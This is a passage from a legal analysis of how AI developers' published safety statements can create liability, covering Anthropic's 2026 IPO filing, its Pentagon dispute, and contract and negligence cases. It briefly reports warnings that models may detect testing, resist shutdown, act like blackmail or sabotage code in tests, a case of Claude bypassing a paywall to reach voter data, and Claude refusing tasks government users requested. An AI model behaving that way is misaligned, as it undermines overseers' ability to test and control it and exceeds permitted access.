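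The 1995 Act's safe harbour for forward-looking statements does not cover those made in connection with an initial public offering. For listed companies, it protects a forecast if the company accompanies it with meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. A company going public can still rely on an older, judge-made doctrine under which specific warnings can make a forecast immaterial. This is one reason prospectuses contain so many warnings.

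### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages are about risks, compared with 38 in SpaceX's filing. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal form as consistent with its "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". It also carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the document's accuracy, so investors cannot treat the agency's review as confirmation of Anthropic's safety statements.

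Anthropic attaches disclaimers to its broadest promises. "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose," it wrote, in a passage quoted in the Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It describes efforts to reduce catastrophic risks but gives "no assurance that our efforts will be successful". These disclaimers would make it hard for an investor to claim that the company had guaranteed safe AI.

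Some of its warnings go well beyond boilerplate. In a draft of the filing, Anthropic wrote that models may recognise when it is testing them, which creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing*). It also warned that it may discover some capabilities only after deploying a model (The New Republic, *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). These admissions protect Anthropic when it expresses confidence in a model elsewhere, because it has told investors how limited the tests are, but they would not protect a false account of which tests it ran.

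Anthropic also promised to keep testing its models before release, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report that draws on Politico. This is partly a promise about the future, and the statutory safe harbour does not cover it. It also implies that Anthropic was already testing its models before release, which was either true or false when the registration statement took effect. Anthropic added that it could not guarantee the tests would work, but an investor could still complain if the company had released a model without testing it.

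The detailed rules for those tests are in Anthropic's safety policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which Anthropic has revised several times since 2023 and which reached version 3.4 in July. Any description of the policy in the registration statement had to be accurate when the statement took effect, but a later revision would not make that description retroactively false. Courts disagree about when Rule 10b-5 requires a company to update a statement that was true when made. An investor would have a stronger claim if Anthropic kept describing the old policy after changing it, or had already decided on a change when it sold the shares.

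According to Newsbeast, Anthropic warned investors that its public positions on AI safety and regulation could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government contracts. Warning that officials may dislike its views does not excuse the company if a court finds one of its safety claims false, which is a separate risk.

According to Wang and Soni, the draft omitted the amount Anthropic spends on safety research, although the company had said that about 6% of its research computing power went to safety in a sample week in July. The omission could create liability under Section 11 only if SEC rules required the amount to be disclosed or if leaving it out made something else in the document misleading. Investors could argue that the omission was misleading if a company called safety central to its business but spent little on it. Anthropic would answer that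 it had described returns on its safety investment as unclear and said it had to divide limited funds among safety, computing power and staff.

### The offering and the pledge that came with it

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and sold about 980 million of them, raising $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Trading began on Nasdaq the next day. News reports of the first day's trading mentioned no investor suit. Moran's *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (2026) mentions one suit over catastrophic harm, brought by advocacy groups.

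Investors had little to recover in a lawsuit while the shares traded above the $83 offering price. Section 11 measures damages from the price the investor paid or the offering price, whichever is lower. Someone who bought at the opening price of $111.50 and sold at $90 would have lost $21.50 a share but could recover nothing under Section 11. If the same person sold at $70, the maximum would be $13 a share. Across the whole offering, each $10 fall below $83 could expose Anthropic to up to $9.8 billion in damages, which it could reduce by proving that something other than the alleged misstatement had caused the fall.

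The tracing requirement could limit these claims. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Section 11 plaintiffs must have bought shares issued under the misleading registration statement. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's employees, other than its founders, could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Someone who bought on the open market may therefore be unable to prove that a share came from the offering rather than from an employee. Investors who received shares directly from the underwriters would not have that problem. The companies that bought $26 billion of shares in a separate private placement, including Nvidia and Microsoft, cannot sue under Section 11 over those shares.

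On its first day of trading, Anthropic published a message from its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes his pledge: "to state it unequivocally, we will pace the training and deployment of AI systems". He said the company would take as long as it needed to be confident that the systems were safe and under human control, and would not give in to business or political pressure.

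Section 11 does not cover the pledge, because the registration statement had already taken effect when it was made. Under Rule 10b-5, the pledge is a promise about the future that depends on the company's confidence. An investor would have to show that Amodei did not mean it or had no reasonable basis for it, perhaps with records of a release that Anthropic had already scheduled over its safety team's objections. The statutory safe harbour might not protect Anthropic, since a court could well find that a message celebrating the offering was made in connection with the offering.

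The pledge is also in some tension with what Anthropic had told investors. In the filing, it warned that models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to KSAT. It also said that staying at the frontier requires a steady stream of overlapping releases, Wang and Soni report. The newsletter thezvi concluded from the filing that, apart from admitting outside evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the whole industry did. Anthropic could reply that delaying its own unsafe model is different from slowing the industry, and that warning of a risk does not contradict a promise to try to prevent it. Shareholders could still quote the pledge if Anthropic rushes a model and an accident follows, or the passage about frequent releases if it delays a model and loses revenue.

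The day before Anthropic's shares began trading, about 80 researchers, executives and academics called the company reckless, and other critics had already accused it of reneging on safety promises, according to The National's *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX* (2026). That publicity could help Anthropic in court, because a buyer who had heard the accusation of reneging would find it harder to argue that the company had concealed a broken promise. A general charge of recklessness, however, would not have revealed a specific false statement.

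### Warning of a risk that has already happened

A warning can mislead investors if it describes as a possibility something that has already happened. In 2018, Google discovered that a software flaw had exposed the private data of users of its social network Google+. Its parent company, Alphabet, did not disclose the flaw and told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court ruled in 2021 that investors could sue, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. In 2023, the same court allowed a similar suit against Facebook, which had warned that someone could misuse its users' data. Investors alleged that Facebook knew at the time that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so.

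Other courts have been less receptive. A different appeals court held in *Bondali v. Yum! Brands* (2015) that risk factors are "inherently prospective in nature", so a reasonable investor would not read them as a report of what has already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without resolving the disagreement. Judge Engelmayer dismissed the SEC's claim about SolarWinds' risk factors because the company had warned clearly enough of a serious attack, and smaller incidents in 2020 did not require it to revise the warning.

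Anthropic warned that its models could resist shutdown or behave in ways resembling blackmail. NDTV's *Anthropic Unveils Blockbuster IPO Plan As First-Half Losses Hit $80 Billion* (2026) reports that AI systems had already sabotaged code, helped with fraud and manipulated information in controlled tests described in Anthropic's research. An investor might object to the word "could" in the warning, although the research was public and a result from a staged test does not mean the same thing has happened to a customer.

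Unauthorised access to other organisations' systems is a harder case because it has happened outside the laboratory. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* includes it among the things Anthropic said its models could do. Anthropic did not present the danger as purely theoretical, since it cited recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of what autonomous AI can cause, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. On the day it filed, Anthropic also disclosed that Claude had bypassed a paywall to reach voter data in Georgia. It said the data was publicly available for a fee and that Claude had not entered the state's registration system.

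These disclosures make it difficult to claim that Anthropic hid the risk. The company would be more exposed if a serious incident had already happened when its registration statement took effect and it had not disclosed it. Section 11 could apply even if nobody at the company knew about the incident. OpenAI, for instance, says it learned of the Hugging Face attack only from the victim. If a developer sold shares before discovering such an attack, its warning that agents "might" break into other systems could be misleading even if every executive believed it. The investor would still have to persuade a court that the warning implied that no such break-in had happened. OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in June and will have to decide how to describe the Hugging Face attack in its prospectus.

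### When statutory disclosures and investor statements conflict

New state laws require AI developers to produce documents that investors' lawyers can compare with what a company told the market. Pao and colleagues call this a "dual misrepresentation risk", because one inconsistency can create liability under both an AI statute and securities or consumer law. They see differences in scope and terminology as common causes of such inconsistencies.

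In their example of a scope problem, a developer's transparency report describes an incident-reporting system that covers only one family of models. If the chief executive then tells investors that the company has robust reporting across all AI systems built on its models, the report contradicts that statement. They advise companies to check investor statements for words such as "all", "every" and "fully".

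A company's statements to regulators and investors can appear to conflict only because they use the same word differently. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk has to pass a threshold of deaths or property damage, while a prospectus may use "catastrophic" in its everyday sense. A developer could truthfully tell California that a particular model poses little catastrophic risk and tell investors that AI might be catastrophic for humanity. An investor could point to a real contradiction if the company told a regulator that a safeguard had failed but told the market that it was working.

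Some of these documents could also help prove intent. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to send the state confidential summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, usually every three months. Connecticut will require large developers to give their officers and directors quarterly summaries of staff reports about catastrophic risk. An executive who received such a summary could not easily claim not to know its contents. However, investors must plead intent before they can demand internal records, so a confidential report will seldom help them start a case unless it leaks or a regulator makes it public. Cruise's investors had a regulator's public action to draw on.

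Pao and colleagues suggest that companies use plain, non-technical language in public, because courts are less likely to measure it against a formal definition. That may be sound legal advice, but it gives developers a reason to tell investors less. In their January article, Pao, Waxman and Piroli call a move towards less precise descriptions "unfortunate but foreseeable". A developer can follow the advice in an earnings call, but not in a statutory report where it must disclose which tests it ran.

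Deadlines add to the problem, because a developer may have to describe the same incident several times before understanding it. New York will require a report within 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, while California generally allows 15 days. Since 2023 the SEC has required listed companies to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. If a company reports a critical safety incident to New York and tells investors two days later that nothing significant has happened, it would need evidence that it had learned in the meantime that the incident was less serious than it first appeared.

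## Contracts: when a published promise becomes a term

An investor or regulator who sues over a safety statement has to show that the statement was misleading. Someone who has a contract with the company only has to show that the company did not do what it promised, even if it intended to at the time. Courts usually award enough money to put the claimant where they would have been if the company had kept its promise. They order the company to perform the promise only when money would be inadequate.

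A contract normally requires an offer, an acceptance and consideration, meaning each side gives something in exchange. Most safety promises lack consideration because the public gives nothing in return. A published promise can still bind a company as an offer to anyone who performs a stated act, as part of a larger contract, as a warranty about a product, or because someone reasonably relied on it.

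### Offers that anyone can accept

In a unilateral contract, one side promises something in return for an act, and the other side accepts by performing the act. The classic case is *Carlill v. Carbolic Smoke Ball Company*, which the English Court of Appeal decided in 1892. The company had advertised that it would pay £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using its inhaler three times a day for two weeks, and that it had deposited £1,000 with a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill used the inhaler as directed and caught influenza. The company argued that the advertisement was puffery and that nobody can make a contract with the whole world. The judges held that the deposit showed the company was serious about its promise, and that a reader could accept the offer by using the inhaler.

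An American court reached the opposite result in *Leonard v. Pepsico* (1999). PepsiCo's television advertisement for a points scheme showed a teenager arriving at school in a Harrier fighter jet, priced at 7,000,000 points. Customers could buy points for 10 cents each, so John Leonard sent a cheque for about $700,000 and asked for the jet, which was worth roughly $23 million. The judge ruled that no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement seriously, and that it was not an offer, partly because it referred customers to a catalogue that did not include the jet.

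Among AI safety commitments, a bounty for reporting flaws is closest to the advertisement in *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co*. A researcher who reports a qualifying flaw has done what the developer asked and can claim the advertised sum, unless the rules leave payment to the developer's discretion. The Seoul signatories pledged not to deploy a model whose risks they cannot contain. That pledge is at least as serious, but the signatories did not ask readers to do anything in return, so no one can accept it by acting on it.

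### Policies inside a larger contract

A policy that is not a contract by itself can become part of one through incorporation by reference. In California, the contract must clearly refer to the policy, the other party must have notice of the reference and agree to it, and the policy must be easy to find.

If a contract incorporates a company's policy, the company may need the other party's consent to change those terms, as *Shaw v. Regents of the University of California* (1997) shows. Douglas Shaw, a plant breeder, had signed an agreement to assign his inventions to the university. The agreement directed him to read the university's patent policy, which gave inventors half of the net royalties. The university later lowered that share and tried to apply the new rate to his strawberry varieties. A state appeal court held that the agreement had incorporated the original policy, so the university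 could not reduce his share without his consent.

A hospital could use the same method to hold an AI developer to its current safety framework, by writing that version into the purchase contract. If the contract instead referred to the framework "as amended from time to time", the developer would keep much of its freedom to change it. Incorporating the framework would not make vague language more definite, so a developer that had promised only to "aim" for a safeguard would be obliged only to aim for it.

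### Warranties about a product

An express warranty is a seller's promise or statement of fact about goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller does not have to use the word "warranty" or intend to give one, but opinions and general praise do not create a warranty.

In *Hauter v. Zogarts* (1975), the packaging of a golf training device said "Completely safe ball will not hit player". The ball struck a 13-year-old boy on the head while he was using the device and caused brain damage. The California Supreme Court treated the sentence as a factual statement about the product and held the sellers liable for breach of warranty.

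A system card that reports how often a model refuses dangerous requests is more like a statement of fact than a slogan. However, it reports results from particular tests, and the developer could argue that it never promised the same rate in ordinary use. A customer would also have to show that the statement was part of the bargain. Even then, the warranty rules cover goods, and courts disagree about whether they extend to software used over the internet.

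### Promises that someone relied on

Promissory estoppel can make a promise binding without consideration. A court may enforce the promise if the company should have expected someone to rely on it, someone did, and refusing to enforce it would be unjust.

*Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009) concerned a promise to one person. Judge Eugene Siler recounts in *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc* (2024) that Barnes's estranged boyfriend had posted nude images of her in a fake profile on Yahoo's website. Yahoo's director of communications told her by phone that she would personally see that the profile was removed, but nothing happened. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let Barnes pursue a claim for promissory estoppel but did not decide whether she would win.

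The *Barnes* court also limited its reasoning in a way that helps companies with published policies. It said that a general policy of monitoring content would not be enough for contract liability, and that to avoid liability Yahoo "need only disclaim any intention to be bound". An AI developer's public framework is much closer to a general policy than to a promise made to one person by phone.

### Why most published policies fail as contracts

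After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for research on aviation security. The airline's website had promised to protect passengers' information, and some passengers sued. In *Dyer v. Northwest Airlines* (2004), a federal judge in North Dakota dismissed their contract claim. He held that broad statements of company policy do not generally create contracts. The passengers had not alleged that they read the policy or relied on it, and they had not identified any loss that contract law would compensate.

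Even a passenger who had read the policy might still have lost. In a similar case against JetBlue the following year, a federal judge in New York accepted that passengers had alleged reliance on the airline's privacy policy but dismissed their contract claim because they had not alleged any economic loss. If an AI developer skips a promised test, a chatbot subscriber faces the same difficulty in showing economic loss, but a business that paid extra for a tested model would have a loss it could calculate.

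People outside a contract usually cannot enforce it, even if it exists partly for their benefit. In *Doe v. Wal-Mart* (2009), workers at foreign factories sued over Wal-Mart's code of conduct for suppliers, which was part of the supply contracts and set standards for pay, hours and safety. They argued that Wal-Mart had promised the suppliers that it would monitor compliance, and that the workers could enforce this promise as its intended beneficiaries. The Ninth Circuit rejected this argument because Wal-Mart had reserved the right to inspect the factories but had not promised to do so.

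That ruling makes it harder to use contracts to protect the public from dangerous AI. Suppose a bank's contract lets it audit a developer's safety tests, but the bank never does. Someone the model later harms has no claim under the contract over the missing audit. The contract could give outsiders rights by naming them, but neither company would have much reason to agree to that.

### The app that promised to unmask bullies

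*Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), in which Siler wrote the Ninth Circuit's opinion, involved a promise to every user. Yolo made an extension to the messaging app Snapchat that let people ask questions and receive anonymous answers, and marketed it mainly to teenagers. The extension eventually had ten million active users. Yolo showed new users notices that it would ban them for "any inappropriate usage" and would reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages.

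Three children and the estate of a fourth, Carson Bride, sued over severe harassment on the app. According to the complaint, one of the children asked Yolo to unmask her harassers and got no response. Carson searched for a way to identify his harassers before he died by suicide in June 2020. His parents then wrote to Yolo several times but received only one automated reply, promising an answer that never came. The company's email address for law enforcement did not work. The plaintiffs said that Yolo had at most ten employees, could never have monitored so many users, and never unmasked anyone.

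Yolo relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. The trial judge dismissed the whole case, reasoning that there would have been no harm without the users' messages.

The appeals court held that this was too simple. It first asked where the duty the company allegedly broke came from. A duty from publishing other people's content cannot support a claim, but one from the company's own promise may. The court then asked what the duty required the company to do. Section 230 still bars the claim if the company can comply only by moderating users' content, but the claim can go ahead if there are other ways to comply.

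*Barnes* had already distinguished making a promise from publishing. The court rejected a claim that Yahoo had carelessly carried out its undertaking to remove content, because removing content is something publishers do. The promissory estoppel claim survived because the duty came from the promise, and making a promise is separate from carrying it out. Siler applied that reasoning to Yolo's notices, although they were standard text shown to everyone and the plaintiffs were suing for misrepresentation. The misrepresentation claims could therefore proceed.

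The families could sue Yolo for saying it would unmask bullies, but their product liability claims could not proceed. They had argued that an anonymous app for teenagers was dangerous by design and that Yolo should have warned them. The court read this as an attempt to hold Yolo responsible for its users' messages, and it refused to treat anonymity as unreasonably dangerous in itself.

The ruling removed one defence, but Yolo could still argue that it had not meant anyone to rely on the notices, or that they were warnings to bullies rather than promises to victims. The court also said that its ruling did not make every breach of a company's terms of service a valid claim.

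The law professor Eric Goldman, in *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos Agent*, objects that the court made the exception far too wide. He argues that plaintiffs can now get around Section 230 by suing over almost anything a site says about its moderation, and that although many will still lose, defending the cases will cost more. In *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up Section 230*, he adds that Yolo's statements clearly never made any enforceable promises. That would be a good answer to a contract claim, but it is less persuasive against a misrepresentation claim, which does not depend on whether the notices were a contract.

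No court is likely to settle the point in this case. Yolo stopped paying its lawyers and defaulted after the case returned to the trial court, so it never tested the defences that the appeals court left open.

For AI developers, the Section 230 part of the ruling matters most where users share content with one another, for example if a company promises to remove sexual deepfakes from its image platform. It may matter less for a chatbot's own answers. Section 230 protects services from liability for information that someone else provides, and courts have not settled whether text generated by a developer's model qualifies. If it does not, a plaintiff suing over that text would not need the exception for promises.

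### What AI companies' terms include

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all incorporate policies into their standard terms, but mainly policies that bind the customer. None of their 2025 terms incorporated the company's safety framework.

| Company | Policy that consumers had to follow | Safety framework left outside | Cap on liability to a consumer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage Policies | Preparedness Framework | $100 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is greater |
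| Anthropic | Usage Policy | Responsible Scaling Policy | $100 or the last six months' payments, whichever is greater |
| Google | Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy | Frontier Safety Framework | $200 or the last 12 months' payments, whichever is greater |

A person who used ChatGPT to plan a cyberattack would therefore break the contract, but OpenAI would not break it by failing to run a test described in its framework. The companies revise their terms often, so anyone bringing a claim has to rely on the version that applied at the time.

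Several standard clauses make it harder to make the framework part of the contract in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their consumer services "as is", which disclaims promises about quality that the law might otherwise imply. Under an integration clause, the written terms are the whole agreement, so a customer cannot easily add a blog post or a sentence from a system card. In its consumer terms, Google promised reasonable skill and care but disclaimed any other commitment about its services, except those in its service-specific terms or required by law.

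The caps would make most claims hardly worth bringing, even if they succeeded. Someone who had paid OpenAI $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, compared with $120 from Anthropic for the same payments. OpenAI's consumer terms also required most American users to take disputes to individual arbitration unless they had opted out, so they could not combine small claims in a class action.

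These clauses have limits. Under the sales law that most states have adopted, a general disclaimer cannot cancel a conflicting express warranty in the same contract, although an integration clause may keep the warranty out of the contract. California does not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. Its Supreme Court confirmed in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) that this rule also covers caps on damages, but that a company may cap what it owes for a simple breach of contract. The terms also do not bind an attorney general who sues for deception, because the state never agreed to them.

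Business customers got more, including a contractual promise from all three companies not to train models on the customers' data without permission. The companies also made this promise in their marketing, and it became a contract term because corporate buyers would not hand over confidential documents without it. In its business terms, OpenAI also promised that its services would conform in all material respects to their documentation. A customer could argue that a system card counts as documentation, but OpenAI would probably reply that the word means technical instructions.

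In other respects, the business terms also protected the companies. They generally limited liability to about a year's fees, with some exceptions, and Google's cloud agreement had each side confirm that it had not relied on any statement outside the contract. That confirmation contradicts the reliance a customer would need to prove for promissory estoppel. Large buyers can negotiate better terms, but their contracts are seldom public.

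### Anthropic's usage policy at the Pentagon

Litigation has provided an unusually clear view of Anthropic's negotiation with the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. The dispute concerned restrictions on the department as a customer, which the department wanted removed.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the terms. Since March 2025 the department had used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model for national security work, through other companies' platforms. Those companies had agreed to a usage policy less restrictive than the standard commercial one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In July 2025 the department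 also gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see how the department was using the model, so it might never have learned of a violation.

In autumn 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic replace all the restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop all of them except the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. He offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the terms.

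The department held that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, the department would label the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the department formally applied the label in early March. Anthropic was the first American company to receive the label, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026).

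In its memorandum justifying the label, the department began with the contract terms, which it said would constrain it "beyond what is in the law". It also accused Anthropic of demanding an approval role in military operations. The official who wrote the memorandum later explained that Anthropic had said the department could call it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the prohibitions. The department had treated this offer to consider exceptions as a demand for a veto.

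Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on most of its claims. She held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misapplied a procurement law aimed at sabotage by adversaries. She also wrote that the department was free to choose another AI supplier. Her ruling protects a company from punishment for speaking publicly about its terms, but does not require any customer to accept them.

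The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., however, upheld the label under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. It had refused to suspend the label in April, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military decisions during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

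The majority relied partly on how Claude behaves. The judges noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into the model, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). They thought the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to block uses the department believed its contract allowed. Under this statute, they wrote, the risk depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, 2026, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*). The majority had "no quarrel" with the California ruling.

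A customer can break a usage policy and answer for the breach later, but cannot make a model do something it has been trained to refuse. Judge Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The one case of refused requests she discussed was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model rather than Claude Gov. These findings weaken the fear of sudden interference, but they do not rule out a future model that refuses more.

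The appeals court also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The department wrote in its own memorandum that the contract clearly permitted the use. In the California case, no one disputed that Amodei had told the department Anthropic had no objection. Neither court was deciding a breach-of-contract claim, so neither had to give a binding interpretation of the usage policy.

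Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. AFPI, a policy group that supported the government in the case, argues that a company cannot embed itself in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations". That is a good reason for the department to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a weaker reason to bar its contractors from using Claude in their defence work.

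On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argued in its petition that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a small basis for a prediction.

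If the ruling stands, a company that writes its safety principles into a defence contract risks losing more than that contract. Whether or not it stands, the people the two prohibitions were meant to protect would have little recourse. An American who believed the department had used Claude for mass surveillance could not sue under the usage policy, for much the same reason that the factory workers could not sue Wal-Mart. Anthropic could also give up the prohibitions in its next negotiation without asking anyone outside the company.

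### False assurances to a government buyer

A supplier that falsely tells the government it met a contract's terms may also violate the False Claims Act. The act covers anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. The supplier can owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. A whistleblower can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the recovery. This matters for AI because employees may be the only people who know that a developer skipped a test.

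In July 2025 Illumina, a maker of genetic sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies systems with security flaws while falsely stating that its software met cybersecurity standards. The government said Illumina's claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had exploited the flaws. Illumina did not admit liability.

A developer could face a similar case if it billed an agency for a model and certified that it had run the tests in its safety framework, knowing that it had not. The false statement would have to be material to the government's decision to pay. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court called that standard "demanding". It said that if the government keeps paying a supplier it knows has broken a requirement, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material.

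## Negligence: a company's own policy as evidence

A person injured by a product can sue the company for negligence even if they had no contract with it and never believed anything it said. The claimant must prove that the company owed a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that the failure caused the harm. A published safety policy can help prove the first two, if the judge lets the jury see it.

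### How a web page gets into evidence

A party offering a web page as evidence must first authenticate it, which means giving the jury enough evidence to find that the page is what the party claims. This is rarely difficult for a current page. A witness can testify that they visited the site and made the copy, or the company may hand over the document in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

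Pages that a company has since edited or deleted are harder to use as evidence. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, keeps dated copies of web pages in its Wayback Machine. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court in New York accepted such copies because an Archive employee had explained how the system makes them. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another appeals court held that a judge should not have accepted an archived page as accurate without such testimony. Even an authenticated copy saved in March does not prove what the page contained at the time of an accident in June.

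The next obstacle is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Courts generally exclude hearsay, but they don't apply the rule to a party's own statement when the opposing party offers it. OpenAI therefore cannot use the hearsay rule to keep out its own blog post. But if OpenAI itself offered the post to prove that it had tested a model, it would need an exception to the rule or a witness who knew about the tests.

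Federal courts treat what employees say about their work as the company's own statement if they say it while still employed there. California is stricter and generally requires the company to have authorised the person to speak for it. Neither rule covers a researcher who criticises a developer the week after resigning, so a claimant would usually have to call that researcher as a witness.

### When a promise creates the duty

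American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger, but a person who starts to help can acquire a duty to do it carefully. The usual statement of this rule is section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute that many courts follow. The section applies to someone who undertakes a service for another person and should recognise that the other's safety depends on it. If he performs the service carelessly, he is liable for physical harm when his carelessness increased the risk or when the harm happened because the other person relied on him.

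Section 324A extends this liability to third parties, such as the tenants of a landlord who hires a lift inspector. It keeps increased risk and reliance as alternative conditions and adds a third, that the inspector took over a duty the landlord already owed the tenants.

*Florence v. Goldberg* (1978) met the reliance condition. The New York City police had stationed a guard at a school crossing. A mother who walked her six-year-old to school saw the guard there every day for two weeks, then took a job and stopped going. One day the guard was ill, the police sent no replacement, and a taxi hit the child. New York's highest court held the city liable because the mother had relied on the guard when she stopped walking the child to school.

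The claimant in *Paz v. State of California* (2000) met none of the conditions. The builders of a housing project had agreed to install traffic signals at a dangerous junction but had not yet done so when a car and a motorcycle collided there. The California Supreme Court held that the builders owed the injured motorcyclist no duty under section 324A. The lack of signals had not made the junction more dangerous than before, and nobody had relied on them.

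An unkept AI safety pledge usually resembles the missing signals more than the missing guard, since few people could show that a developer's promise to run a test led them to take less care. A parent who stopped checking a child's conversations after switching on a chatbot's parental controls would have a much better claim if the controls failed. The Restatement also leaves open whether a promise counts as an undertaking if the person who made it never started to carry it out.

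In most product cases the claimant doesn't need this theory, because a company must take reasonable care in designing its products and warning about their dangers, whatever it has promised. The theory matters more when the claimant alleges that a developer failed to do something the law might not otherwise require, such as telling the police about a dangerous user.

### When the duty already exists

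When a company already owes a duty of care, its policy can help the jury decide what reasonable care required. Most states admit a company's internal safety rules for this purpose but do not treat them as the legal standard. California's leading case, *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), concerned a fatal collision with a police car. The state Supreme Court held that the jury should have seen the department's own rules on emergency driving, although breaking them would not by itself prove negligence.

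In *Wal-Mart v. Wright* (2002), Indiana's Supreme Court drew a fine distinction between using a company's policy as evidence and using it as the legal standard of care. Ruth Ann Wright had slipped on a puddle at a Wal-Mart, and the jury saw the store's manual on dealing with spills. The trial judge told jurors they could treat the manual as evidence of what Wal-Mart itself regarded as ordinary care. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial because of that instruction. Jurors could consider the manual, but they had to judge Wal-Mart by what a reasonable store would do, because a company may set itself higher standards than ordinary care requires.

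The court was concerned that a stricter rule would punish companies for setting high standards. If a store's own manual set its legal duty, a store that told staff to inspect the floor every ten minutes would be negligent after eleven, while a competitor with no manual might escape liability. Virginia courts go further and generally keep private safety rules from the jury, for much the same reason.

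The rule gives AI developers only partial protection. A developer can tell the jury that its framework exceeds industry practice, but the jury will still hear that the company thought a precaution was worthwhile and didn't take it. That evidence is strongest when the precaution was meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered, so a developer's failure to test a model for biological weapons risks would mean little in a suit over bad medical advice.

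### Knowledge, punitive damages and later precautions

A company has to guard only against harms it could reasonably have foreseen. Its own risk assessment is good evidence of what it could foresee, and a claimant can use it even if parts of it were wrong, because the issue is what the company had in mind.

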